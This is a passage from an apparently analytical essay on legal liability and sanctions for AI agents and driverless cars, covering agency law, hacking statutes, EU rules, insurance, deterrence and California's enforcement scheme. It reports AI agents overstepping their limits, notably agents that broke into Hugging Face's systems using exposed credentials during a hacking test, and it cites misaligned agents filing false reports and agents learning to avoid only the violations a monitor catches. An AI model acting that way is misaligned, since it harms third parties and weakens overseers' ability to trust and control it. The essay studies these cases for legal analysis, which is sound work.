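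Let p be the principal, h the helper, A an action and t an injured third party. DoesFor(h, p, A) means that h does A on p's behalf, and IntFor(h, p, A) means that h intends A in p's interest. W stands for "p intends that h do A on p's behalf". Then h depends on p for A if

Dep(p, h, A) ≡ Goal(p, A) ∧ W ∧ Bel(h, W) ∧ IntFor(h, p, A).

In words, A is one of p's goals, p wants h to do it on p's behalf, h believes this, and h intends to do it in p's interest. Smith added the last condition to exclude rivals. In one of her examples, the violinist Peter wants to be a soloist in Bach's Double Concerto and hopes that Helen, his former fiancée, will play the other part. Helen knows this and intends to play, but for her own sake, so she is not his helper.

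The principal is responsible for the helper's action if

Reflex(p, h, A) ≡ Dep(p, h, A) ∧ DoesFor(h, p, A) ∧ O(¬A) ∧ (DoesFor(h, p, A) → Damage(t)).

For the principal to be liable, the helper must also have acted on the principal's behalf, and the act must have been illegal and have caused the damage. If a driver takes his principal's truck out on a Sunday to amuse his friends and injures them, the principal is not liable, because the driver was acting for himself.

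The formula uses the same A for the helper's task and for the wrong. Read literally, it therefore covers only principals who wanted the illegal act, and they would usually be liable without it. It gives no liability in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's goal was to solve the test, which was not illegal, rather than to break into Hugging Face. Smith's informal list of conditions is better, because it requires only that the helper committed the wrong while doing the principal's work. A corrected formula would use A for the task and B for a wrong committed while doing it. OpenAI blames "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which suggests that its models, unlike the Sunday driver, were still doing the work they had been given.

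A harder problem is Smith's rule that a principal can be responsible only if the helper is. If a software agent cannot be legally responsible for anything, its principal cannot be responsible in this way either. Smith left open whether artificial agents can act or intend in the required sense.

American agency law avoids the question by treating a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. As Dickinson Wright concludes, this works against companies, because they cannot say that their agent acted on its own. But it may also leave victims worse off than if an employee had broken in. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even when the employer is not at fault, whereas the owner of an instrument is usually liable only for careless or deliberate use of it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible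 for its own statements, but it also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Courts could close this gap by asking whether the company would have been liable if an employee had done the same thing. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that agents can do things that would be very hard for a person, so judges and jurors may struggle with the comparison. For example, they would find it difficult to say what an employee who carried out 17,000 actions in under two days would have known about each one.

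### Statutes that require intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, seems to fit the intrusions best. Anyone who has lost at least $5,000 through a violation can sue under it. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), victims can seek the costs of investigation and repair as well as lost business, the losses Hugging Face would have trouble recovering in a negligence claim. But the Act's main hacking offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

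Alston & Bird distinguish three situations. If a person tells an agent to break into a rival's server, the person has the intent and the agent is the means. If the person gives a vague order, such as "get me the rival's prices", a court may ask whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable result. A defendant who deliberately avoids finding out how an agent gets its results may count as having known, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. If neither the developer nor the operator expected the intrusion, intent is very hard to prove, unless they had ignored warnings or switched off safeguards.

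Cohen and her co-authors see a way round this in a clause about recklessness. They suggest that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards deliberately reduced could count as reckless. But the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result recklessly causes damage. The access itself must be intentional, so the clause does not cover OpenAI if it was only reckless about whether its models would get into other companies' systems, unless a court stretches the meaning of intentional access.

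Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Act and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a program that Robert Morris, then a student, released in 1988 and that spread through university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not directed the program after releasing it. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, though it did more damage than he expected, whereas OpenAI apparently did not want its models to enter anyone else's computers. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, is limited as a precedent in the same way. The court allowed a claim over a remote software update that caused unintended damage, but the carmaker had meant to send the update to those cars.

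British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause serious harm online. Britain's computer misuse law dates from 1990 and was not written with such systems in mind.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil suit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law does not make anyone strictly liable, and the defendant can still deny causing the harm, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others share the fault.

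Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, in the first prominent attempt to use hacking law against an AI developer. LASST says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. OpenAI says that the suit is completely without merit.

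AB 316 bars OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted alone, but OpenAI can still deny knowledge, which LASST has to prove. The suit therefore also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, as Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If LASST can prove this, it will have little need for AB 316.

LASST must also show that it is entitled to sue. It is suing under California's unfair competition law and seeks an order against further intrusions. Since 2004, private claimants under that law have had to show that they lost money or property. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports LASST's statement that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked it. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI can argue that AB 316 does not apply to a group that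 the intrusion did not harm.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the requirement of intent (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It was still a bill when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

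According to MeriTalk, the bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This would remove the main obstacle in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI was testing its models for that ability. The dispute would then be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as in negligence. That test is sensible for a damages claim but more troubling in criminal law, because people could go to prison for carelessness under the "had reason to know" standard. Murphy has said that the heads of big AI companies should face prison if they do not develop AI responsibly.

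According to MeriTalk, the bill covers operators who knowingly run an agent "that recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. This wording seems to require the agent itself to be reckless, and it is unclear what that means for software. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley describes users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". That standard is clearer because a court can examine what the user knew and did. The bill also faces political opposition. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI, and most of the other Republicans at Hawley's September hearing stressed competition with China.

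### The European Union's rules on proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes defects easier to prove and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

Suppose a woman in Lyon buys a software agent in 2027 to sort her family photos, and it deletes them. She must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult,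 she only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules address the two main problems of proof, the developer's control of the evidence and the difficulty of explaining what a model did. But they would not help Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes.

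The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an agent breaks into a European company's servers, the company therefore has to rely on its own country's rules on fault and proof.

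### Attributing intent without a person

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can deal with intent without a new statute, because legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, and hold people to contracts that their software made without anyone reviewing them. For those contracts, the decision to use the software supplies the intent.

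Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a person or company, without making the system a legal person. They propose five factors, which Mondaq summarises:

- how far the system went beyond what a human directed
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles
- whether its developer designed it to win people's trust
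- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, and how vulnerable the people it deals with are

The intrusion at Hugging Face scores highly on the first two factors and, as a test of hacking, probably on the last. It did not involve winning trust. Gervais and Nay do not weight the factors, so a court cannot tell from their list whether three are enough.

The first factor also weakens the reason for attributing a system's intent to the company. The further a system departs from its instructions, the more natural it is to say that it had a purpose of its own, and the harder it is to say that the company shared it. The fourth factor is odd as evidence of intent, since behaviour that nobody can explain could just as well be a malfunction. The factor is a better reason to make the company bear the burden of proof.

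Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors whom Gervais and Nay cite as opponents, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. The law can instead hold the people behind these programs to a standard of reasonable conduct. This seems the better approach for compensation, because a court can judge what the company should have done without relying on a fiction about intent. Gervais and Nay have a stronger argument about contracts, where the other party relies on what the software appears to promise. Their comparison with corporate crime is weaker, because when a court attributes intent to a corporation, an employee or manager normally had that intent, and in the Hugging Face case there may have been no such person.

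Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would go further and give some AI systems some of the rights and responsibilities that make up legal personhood, partly to create an "individual" that others can sanction. Gervais and Nay object that personhood is "a blunt instrument". Partial personhood is more selective, but the system could not compensate a victim unless it also had money.

### A framework modelled on dogs

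Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph of Harvard start by asking whether anyone controls the agent. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that they sort AI agents by how dangerous they are and by whether they have an owner who can answer for them.

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot offers a discount the airline does not want to honour | Fox: an agent spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
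| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: an armed force uses an AI system | Wolf: an agent empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

The owner of a "Pomeranian" or "pit bull" agent pays for the harm it does. "Fox" and "wolf" agents need other rules because there may be nobody to sue. Weinstock suggests that agents carry a digital collar that identifies their owner, and that a bank's website could refuse any agent without a collar. He also suggests that the law might treat ownerless agents somewhat like corporations, so that they could sue and be sued.

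The framework is easy to grasp, and the collar is practical because even a well-designed liability rule doesn't help a victim who cannot find the defendant. But the collar has to be secure. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials they had found. An agent that can do that might also use somebody else's collar.

The categories also fail to separate an agent that has no owner from one that has escaped its owner's control, though the two call for different responses. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario. But the agents belonged to OpenAI, which admitted it within days, so they were pit bulls that had got loose. A company that loses control of its agent still owns it. If losing control were enough to reclassify the agent as a wolf, the most careless companies would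 have the best chance of avoiding liability.

Animal law offers useful rules for harm caused by AI agents. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a dog was strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, if he knew the dog was dangerous. The keeper of a wolf was strictly liable whether he knew or not. Applied to AI, the rule for dogs would make a developer strictly liable for further attacks once its agents had attacked somebody. The rule for wolves would make it strictly liable for the first attack too if the agent belonged to a dangerous class.

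Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* objects more generally, arguing that nobody can design a legal framework for such a general technology from scratch. It proposes letting existing agency law develop gradually instead. This would avoid rigid categories, but victims would have to wait for precedents, and agency law would help little if nobody could identify the principal.

Incorporating an ownerless agent would not provide a human whom the law can hold to account. The law already recognises non-human legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that these all act through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An agent with no owner has no such officeholder.

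### Who can actually pay

A judgment is worth only what the defendant can pay. Stradella and her co-authors made this point about robots in the 2012 proceedings of Boissier and colleagues. If a robot has no assets and it alone is liable, its suppliers go unpaid and its victims uncompensated. A large developer can pay for most intrusions itself, but a small firm that rents an agent may not be able to. Insurance is the usual solution.

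Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss caused by an agent. The expected total is $10 million a year, and a fund of $20 million would nearly always be enough. But if all the firms use the same model, a single flaw could affect them all at once. There might then be no losses in 99 years out of 100 and losses of $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the $1 billion loss would bankrupt the fund. For harm by ownerless agents, Weinstock proposes pools funded by the industry, government compensation funds or shared liability. A government fund could cover the losses in the bad year, but taxpayers would then bear a risk that the developers had created.

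Insurance also works poorly with theories that base liability on intent, because liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder caused on purpose. If a court followed Gervais and Nay and attributed an agent's intent to the small firm that used it, the firm's insurer might refuse to pay, and the victim could receive less than if the firm had been found merely negligent.

Another solution is to collect the money in advance. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents trade through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold a payment until an agreed condition is met. When one agent hires another to process data, it deposits the fee, and the contract releases it once the second agent proves that it has done the work. Since agents start with no assets, Xu also suggests that they use their reputation as collateral and lose some of it if they default.

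A deposit gives quick and certain payment if a program can check whether the agent has done what it agreed to do. It does much less for outsiders. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI's models for the test, so it would have had no deposit to claim. Losing reputation may deter an agent, but it does not compensate the victim, and in Xu's design agents can issue their own identities, so an agent with a ruined reputation might start again under a new identity. A platform could instead require each operator to deposit real money before its agent may act. If the deposit were $10,000 and the agent caused a loss of $40,000, the victim would still have to pursue the operator for the other $30,000.

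Developers can also shift losses by contract. Dickinson Wright describes new commercial terms from a major AI provider that make the business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. Suppose a bookkeeping firm rents an agent on such terms, and the agent breaks into a client's bank. The bank never agreed to the terms, so it can sue the provider as well as the firm. But if it sues only the firm, the terms may prevent the firm from recovering the money from the provider, even if the fault lay in the model. AB 316 does not change this, because it restricts what defendants can argue about autonomy, not how companies divide losses. The EU directive forbids companies to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract, but it protects only natural persons, so it would not help the bookkeeping firm.

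## Sanctions and whether they work on machines and companies

A company can compensate everyone its machines harm and still keep breaking a rule if compensation costs less than obeying it. A sanction, unlike compensation, responds to the violation rather than the victim's loss, so it can apply even when nobody has lost anything.

Suppose a robotaxi stops in a cycle lane to pick up a passenger and scratches a parked bicycle. If the operator pays the owner $80 for the repair, the payment is compensation. If it pays the city $300 because the law forbids stopping there, the payment is a sanction. If the city instead sells permits to stop in the lane for $300, an operator that buys one is paying a price and does nothing wrong by stopping. If the city keeps the operator's cars off the street until they can recognise cycle lanes, that is a safety restriction, which the city could have imposed before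 any car stopped there.

Although the fine and the permit cost the same, a city should respond differently when the operator pays repeatedly. It should be happy to sell a thousand permits, but a thousand fines mean that the ban is not working and give the city a reason to raise the fine or try something else. A sanction such as a fine ends when the operator pays, even if the fault remains, whereas a safety restriction should last as long as the danger does.

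### Purposes and types of sanction

Sanctions traditionally have four purposes. Deterrence makes violations less attractive to the offender and to others who might do the same. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve. Incapacitation takes away the offender's means of repeating the violation, and reform changes the offender so that it is no longer inclined to repeat it.

These purposes can justify different responses. Suppose a company discovers that its cars sometimes run red lights, repairs the software and tells the regulator the same day. Nothing more is then needed for incapacitation or reform. A fine might still deter other companies from careless testing, but it might also deter them from reporting faults they find. Whether retribution is justified depends on whether somebody at the company was to blame.

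*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues) defines a sanction more broadly, as a reaction to the violation of a norm or to compliance with it, mainly intended to promote compliance, so praise can be a sanction too. The paper's main example is a market in which households with solar panels sell electricity through a broker, and where reactions differ in several ways.

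| Difference | Example | Contrasting example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or positive | Customers sue a broker after a power cut | Neighbours thank Joseph for suggesting that they sell their power jointly |
| Formal or informal | The regulator fines an energy provider 1–5% of its monthly profit | Customers tell others that the broker is unreliable |
| Aimed at another or at oneself | Joseph trusts Mary less after her solar panel fails | Mary blames herself for skipping its maintenance |
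| Direct or indirect | The regulator bars a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days | A bad reputation costs the broker future business |

The example also shows how compensation can be confused with sanctions. The broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if the neighbours deliver at least 1,000 in a month, and $0.02 otherwise. John, Joseph and Mary each promise 350. If Mary's panel delivers nothing, John and Joseph each earn $7 instead of $17.50. Nardin and colleagues list a demand for compensation among the possible sanctions. But if John asks Mary for exactly $10.50, he is asking her to cover his loss, which he could reasonably do even if he didn't want to influence how she looks after her panel.

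They also argue that a norm should not have a single fixed sanction. John and Joseph might do nothing, because hardware fails unpredictably and Mary has always been conscientious. Software agents that sanction one another would need a way to take such facts into account.

### How a program can decide on a sanction

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* describes a programming language, NPL(s), that keeps sanctions in separate rules from the norms they support. In its main example, an agent called Alice must bring about a certain state within three seconds once a reading exceeds 5. If Alice misses the deadline, the program consults a sanction rule:

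sr1(A, V): not emergency(A) → sanction(A, fine(V)).

This means that agent A receives a fine of V unless A is in an emergency. Suppose the reading is 20 and Alice has no emergency. The rule adds a fine of 20 to the program's list of facts but does not yet charge Alice. A second norm obliges another agent, Bob, to apply the fine within two seconds, after multiplying it by a factor that depends on the circumstances. With a factor of 10, Bob must charge Alice 200. If Bob fails, another sanction rule removes Bob from the system.

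The emergency affects only whether Alice is fined, so her failure still violates the norm even when no fine follows. Slavkovik and colleagues separate norms from enforcement policy for the same reason. The example also makes explicit that somebody has to carry out a sanction and may neglect to.

The agents' design divides the work among five components. In a marketplace where software agents translate documents for one another, for example, the Detector registers that a translation was late. The Evaluator establishes that lateness breaks a norm and chooses a sanction in light of the agent's history, so one late job in 200 might lead only to a warning. The Executor delivers the warning. The Controller later checks whether the agent has become more punctual, and the Legislator changes the norms or sanctions if they are not working. Many real schemes have no equivalent of the Controller, so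 they count the penalties they impose but do not find out whether those penalties changed anyone's behaviour.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

If a company cares only about money, a penalty deters a violation when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

p × F > g,

where p is the probability that the violation leads to a penalty, F the size of the penalty and g the gain. A $300 fine with a 2% chance of detection costs $6 per violation on average. If stopping in the cycle lane saves a robotaxi $8 worth of time, the company gains $2 each time it breaks the rule. The city could deter it by raising the fine above $400 or by catching more than 2.7% of the stops.

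The formula assumes that the city never fines a car that obeyed the rule. If q is the chance that a lawful stop leads to a fine by mistake, then obeying has an expected cost too, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × F > g.

If the city wrongly fines 0.5% of lawful stops, the $300 fine makes the expected penalty for an illegal stop only $4.50 higher than for a lawful one. A fine of any size has no deterrent effect if lawful and unlawful conduct are equally likely to be fined, as with the speed camera that cannot tell a driver at 60 from one at 70.

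A human driver can't predict when they will be caught, if ever, but a company that makes 10,000 illegal stops can expect about 200 fines and budget for them. If the fines total $60,000 and the stops save $80,000, the company still comes out $20,000 ahead. Small fines are therefore a poor deterrent for large fleets. Restrictions are easier to threaten against a fleet, because one regulator controls its permission to operate. Suppose 200 recorded violations bring a 5% chance of a restriction that would cost the company $2 million. This adds $100,000 to the expected cost, for a total of $160,000, which is more than the stops save.

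Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also says in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company. But a documented record of violations, he says, lets the regulator act on patterns.

A regulator deciding on sanctions needs crash rates as well as totals. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo's cars were involved in 536 (94%) of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes that California had recorded for 2026 by 19 November. But Waymo also runs by far the largest service, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per million miles was falling. A regulator that counted only crashes or violations would penalise companies for growing.

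Deterrence also works only on choices. If a car enters a closed lane because its software fails to recognise the traffic cones, no penalty will correct that failure in the software. But a penalty can affect people's decisions about how much to test the software and when to send the car onto the freeway. A higher fine can also make it worth spending more to avoid detection, for instance by keeping fewer records, so penalties for concealment have to rise with it.

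### When a fine becomes a price

The formula implies that adding a small fine can only reduce violations. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) tested this at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, under $3 at the time, for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The other four made no change.

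The number of late parents at the centres with a fine roughly doubled over the following weeks, and it stayed at that level after those centres abolished the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt that they were imposing on the teacher by being late, then felt entitled to buy extra time once lateness had a price. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. Either could explain why abolishing the fine did not reduce lateness, since parents still remembered what they had learned from it.

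A fine can't displace a driverless car's embarrassment, because the car feels none, but the second explanation could easily apply to the company that operates it. An operator that doesn't know how a city will react to illegal stops has reason to be careful. Once it has received a few hundred modest tickets and nothing worse, it can treat them as a running cost.

San Francisco's parking tickets may be an example of this. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the city ticketed Waymo's cars for illegal parking 8,309 times between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, for a total of $957,008 in fines. That averages about $115 a ticket, or $1,700 a day. The fines did not stop the illegal parking, and the number of tickets rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026.

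However, these figures don't show that the company chose to pay rather than comply. A larger fleet making more trips would get more tickets even if each car parked as carefully as before, and the totals don't separate cars that stopped illegally to save time from cars that had nowhere else to stop. There is also no control group of Waymo cars exempt from fines to compare against, as there was in the day-care study.

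Some economists would accept a fine that works as a price. If an illegal stop does $5 of harm to cyclists and saves the operator $8, an expected fine of $5 makes the operator pay for the harm but still lets it stop when that saves more than $5. This reasoning suits illegal parking, where most of the harm is delay, but is a poor fit for running red lights, because the people at risk have a claim that the car stop, and the city cannot sell that claim on their behalf.

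### Can anyone punish a machine?

So far the sanctions have fallen on companies. Punishing the machine itself seems absurd to many people, and there is a serious argument for their view. Punishment has to be bad for the offender and express condemnation that the offender can in principle understand. If a machine cannot suffer or understand blame, a penalty meets neither condition. Shutting down such a robot or deleting its software is therefore not punishment, just as scrapping a car with faulty brakes is not.

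One reply is that sanctions exist to prevent violations, and that a machine's behavior can improve without the machine suffering. A developer who retrains a software agent after it has deleted the wrong files can keep it from doing so again, while a prison sentence often fails to keep a person from reoffending. The developer can also correct every copy of the agent at once.

It follows from the reply that machines may not need punishment, but not that they can be punished. A developer who discovers a dangerous tendency in testing will retrain the agent before it has violated anything, exactly as they would after a violation. Correction therefore does not depend on a past wrong, as a sanction does, and it does not satisfy the demand for retribution either.

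The premise that machines cannot suffer is also less certain now, since researchers disagree about whether advanced AI models could have experiences. If they could, that would be as much a reason for caution as for punishment, because nobody would know how severe a penalty was or whether the copy that received it was the one that had done wrong.

Companies cannot suffer either, yet legislators punish them. A fine works on a company because the people who run it want to keep its money and can understand the condemnation that comes with the fine. An agent that holds money has no such people inside it. If its operator tops up its account after every fine, the operator bears the penalty.

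### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that robots will create a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished for a harm but there is no fitting target. He argues that when an agent causes serious harm, people look for somebody to blame and punish, and that many philosophers think they are right to. Robots will cause more of this harm as they do more, but in his view they do not deserve punishment, and the people who made or used them often will not be culpable enough to deserve it.

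Danaher's problem is narrower than the responsibility gap. Even if Tom, the injured resident in Porter's care home, received an explanation and help, the problem would remain if he or his family also wanted somebody punished.

A sceptic can object that wanting to punish someone does not mean there is a wrongdoer. People also feel angry after an earthquake, and nobody concludes that the law has a gap because it cannot punish the earthquake. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the gap must be filled, but Danaher's main worry is practical. People who cannot find a fitting target may settle for an unfitting one, such as the employee who happened to be supervising, or they may lose confidence in a legal system that seems to let serious harms pass. He also mentions a more hopeful possibility, that the gap could weaken people's attachment to retribution in general.

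The size of the gap depends on how often nobody is culpable. In many of the cases that reach the news, somebody skipped a test or ignored a warning, and the law can punish that person for it.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider whether criminal law should close the gap by convicting the AI system. They focus on "hard AI crime", in which a system does something that would be criminal for a person and no human's wrongdoing accounts for it. They think the usual objections are weaker than they look, since courts already convict corporations. A conviction could also express society's condemnation of what happened, and it might put pressure on developers who would lose a valuable system.

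Abbott and Sarch nevertheless advise against convicting machines. Doing so would require a large change in legal thinking and might suggest that machines have the standing and rights of persons. New offences for careless developers and users, together with wider civil liability, would bring most of the benefits with smaller drawbacks. This seems right, especially for deterrence. If developers are careful because they fear losing a system, a regulator can threaten to withdraw it without putting it on trial.

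### Experiments with language-model agents

Software agents built on language models can read a rule and its penalty, so sanctions might influence them directly, regardless of what they feel. Researchers have begun to test this with games from behavioural economics.

In a public goods game, each agent decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows before the agents share it equally. Suppose four agents have 20 tokens each and the pot grows by 60%. If all contribute everything, each ends with 32. But an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 8 of them, so it would end with 12 more by keeping them, whatever the others do. If agents can pay one token to take three from another agent, the others can together spend five tokens to take 15 from a free-rider, which is more than the 12 it gained. That makes free-riding unprofitable, but each agent would prefer the others to pay.

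David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a game of this kind in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Agents repeatedly chose between a group whose members could sanction or reward one another at their own cost and a group without sanctions. Some language models built up a high level of cooperation and kept it, some moved in and out of cooperating, some cooperated less and less, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, did worst, while several ordinary models cooperated consistently.

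Making sanctions available was therefore not enough to make agents cooperate. An agent that reasons carefully about its own tokens may conclude that contributing and sanctioning are both mistakes, which is correct for a single round but bad for the group over many rounds. The models tested are now old, and later ones may behave differently.

The design also makes the effect of the sanctions hard to measure. Agents chose their group, so those that joined the one with sanctions may have been more cooperative to begin with. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign agents to groups and vary the size of the penalty and the chance of detection separately.

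Ye and Steinhardt's simulations are closer to real enforcement. In them, some misaligned agents filed false reports despite the risk of removal, and stopped when they were removed. Removal worked by incapacitating the agents, so it didn't depend on whether they understood or feared the penalty.

Deterring an agent may also be less useful than it sounds. An agent that obeys a rule only because it expects a penalty has a reason to break the rule when it believes it is not being monitored. If developers repeatedly penalise violations during training, they may teach the agent to avoid all violations or only those the monitor catches, and they cannot tell which from a test that uses the same monitor.

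### California's notices of noncompliance

California's scheme for driverless cars sanctions the company. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can take the first step by issuing a notice of noncompliance, which resembles a traffic ticket but goes to the manufacturer.

The California DMV requires the notice to identify the alleged violation, its time and place, and the car's license plate, and to confirm that the car was driving itself. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends a copy to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours.

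The company has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, but it does not have to defend itself by then. The DMV can ask for more information, including video of the stop, sensor data and the software's steering and braking commands. It then reviews the incident and decides what correction, if any, is necessary. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that the notice goes to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". If the company cannot correct the problem, or if violations recur, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

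The notice does not appear to carry a fine. Neither the statute behind the scheme, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), nor the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) mentions one. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest what the officer alleged. According to the DMV document, a company that fails to pass on a notice in time may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

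A notice is therefore closer to a formal complaint than to a sanction. In the deterrence formula, F is zero for a single violation, so deterrence depends on how the DMV responds to a series of notices. This keeps companies from treating $300 as the price of running a red light. However, a company that receives few notices, or expects the DMV to be patient, has little to fear from each one.

A weakness of the procedure after a traffic stop is that the DMV normally learns about a notice from the company that received it. A company would take a considerable risk by hiding one, since the officer also knows about it. But unless police departments send the DMV their own lists, nobody will routinely spot a missing notice. The DMV does not appear to have published the number of notices by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet compare companies or judge whether violations have become rarer.

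### Restricting or withdrawing a permit

The DMV can restrict a permit before suspending it altogether. It can reduce the number of cars, limit the hours, roads or weather in which they may drive, or require a person in each car. The procedure depends on how urgent the danger is.

| | Ordinary case | Imminent hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | After 30 days' written notice | Immediately |
| Deadline for requesting a hearing | Ten days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | Five days |
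| Time of the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| Effect of the request | The order waits if the DMV has not decided in time | The order stays in force |

In both cases, the California DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. The company doesn't have to serve a minimum period, as it might if the purpose were retribution. The DMV can also impose a restriction without proving that anyone was careless.

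Under California's Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, cities and counties will be able to sue from July 2028 for up to $10,000 for each driverless car that blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Firefighters will almost certainly notice a car that blocks them for half an hour, so the expected penalty could approach $10,000 per violation, compared with $6 for the $300 fine above. That should be well above the cost of sending someone to move the car.

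The 30-minute threshold is generous, however. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) mentions an incident in Austin, Texas, where as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting. The first few minutes matter most in such an emergency, and under a law like California's the company would pay nothing for a delay that short, though it could still have broken the two-minute rule for emergency zones.

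### The order against Waymo

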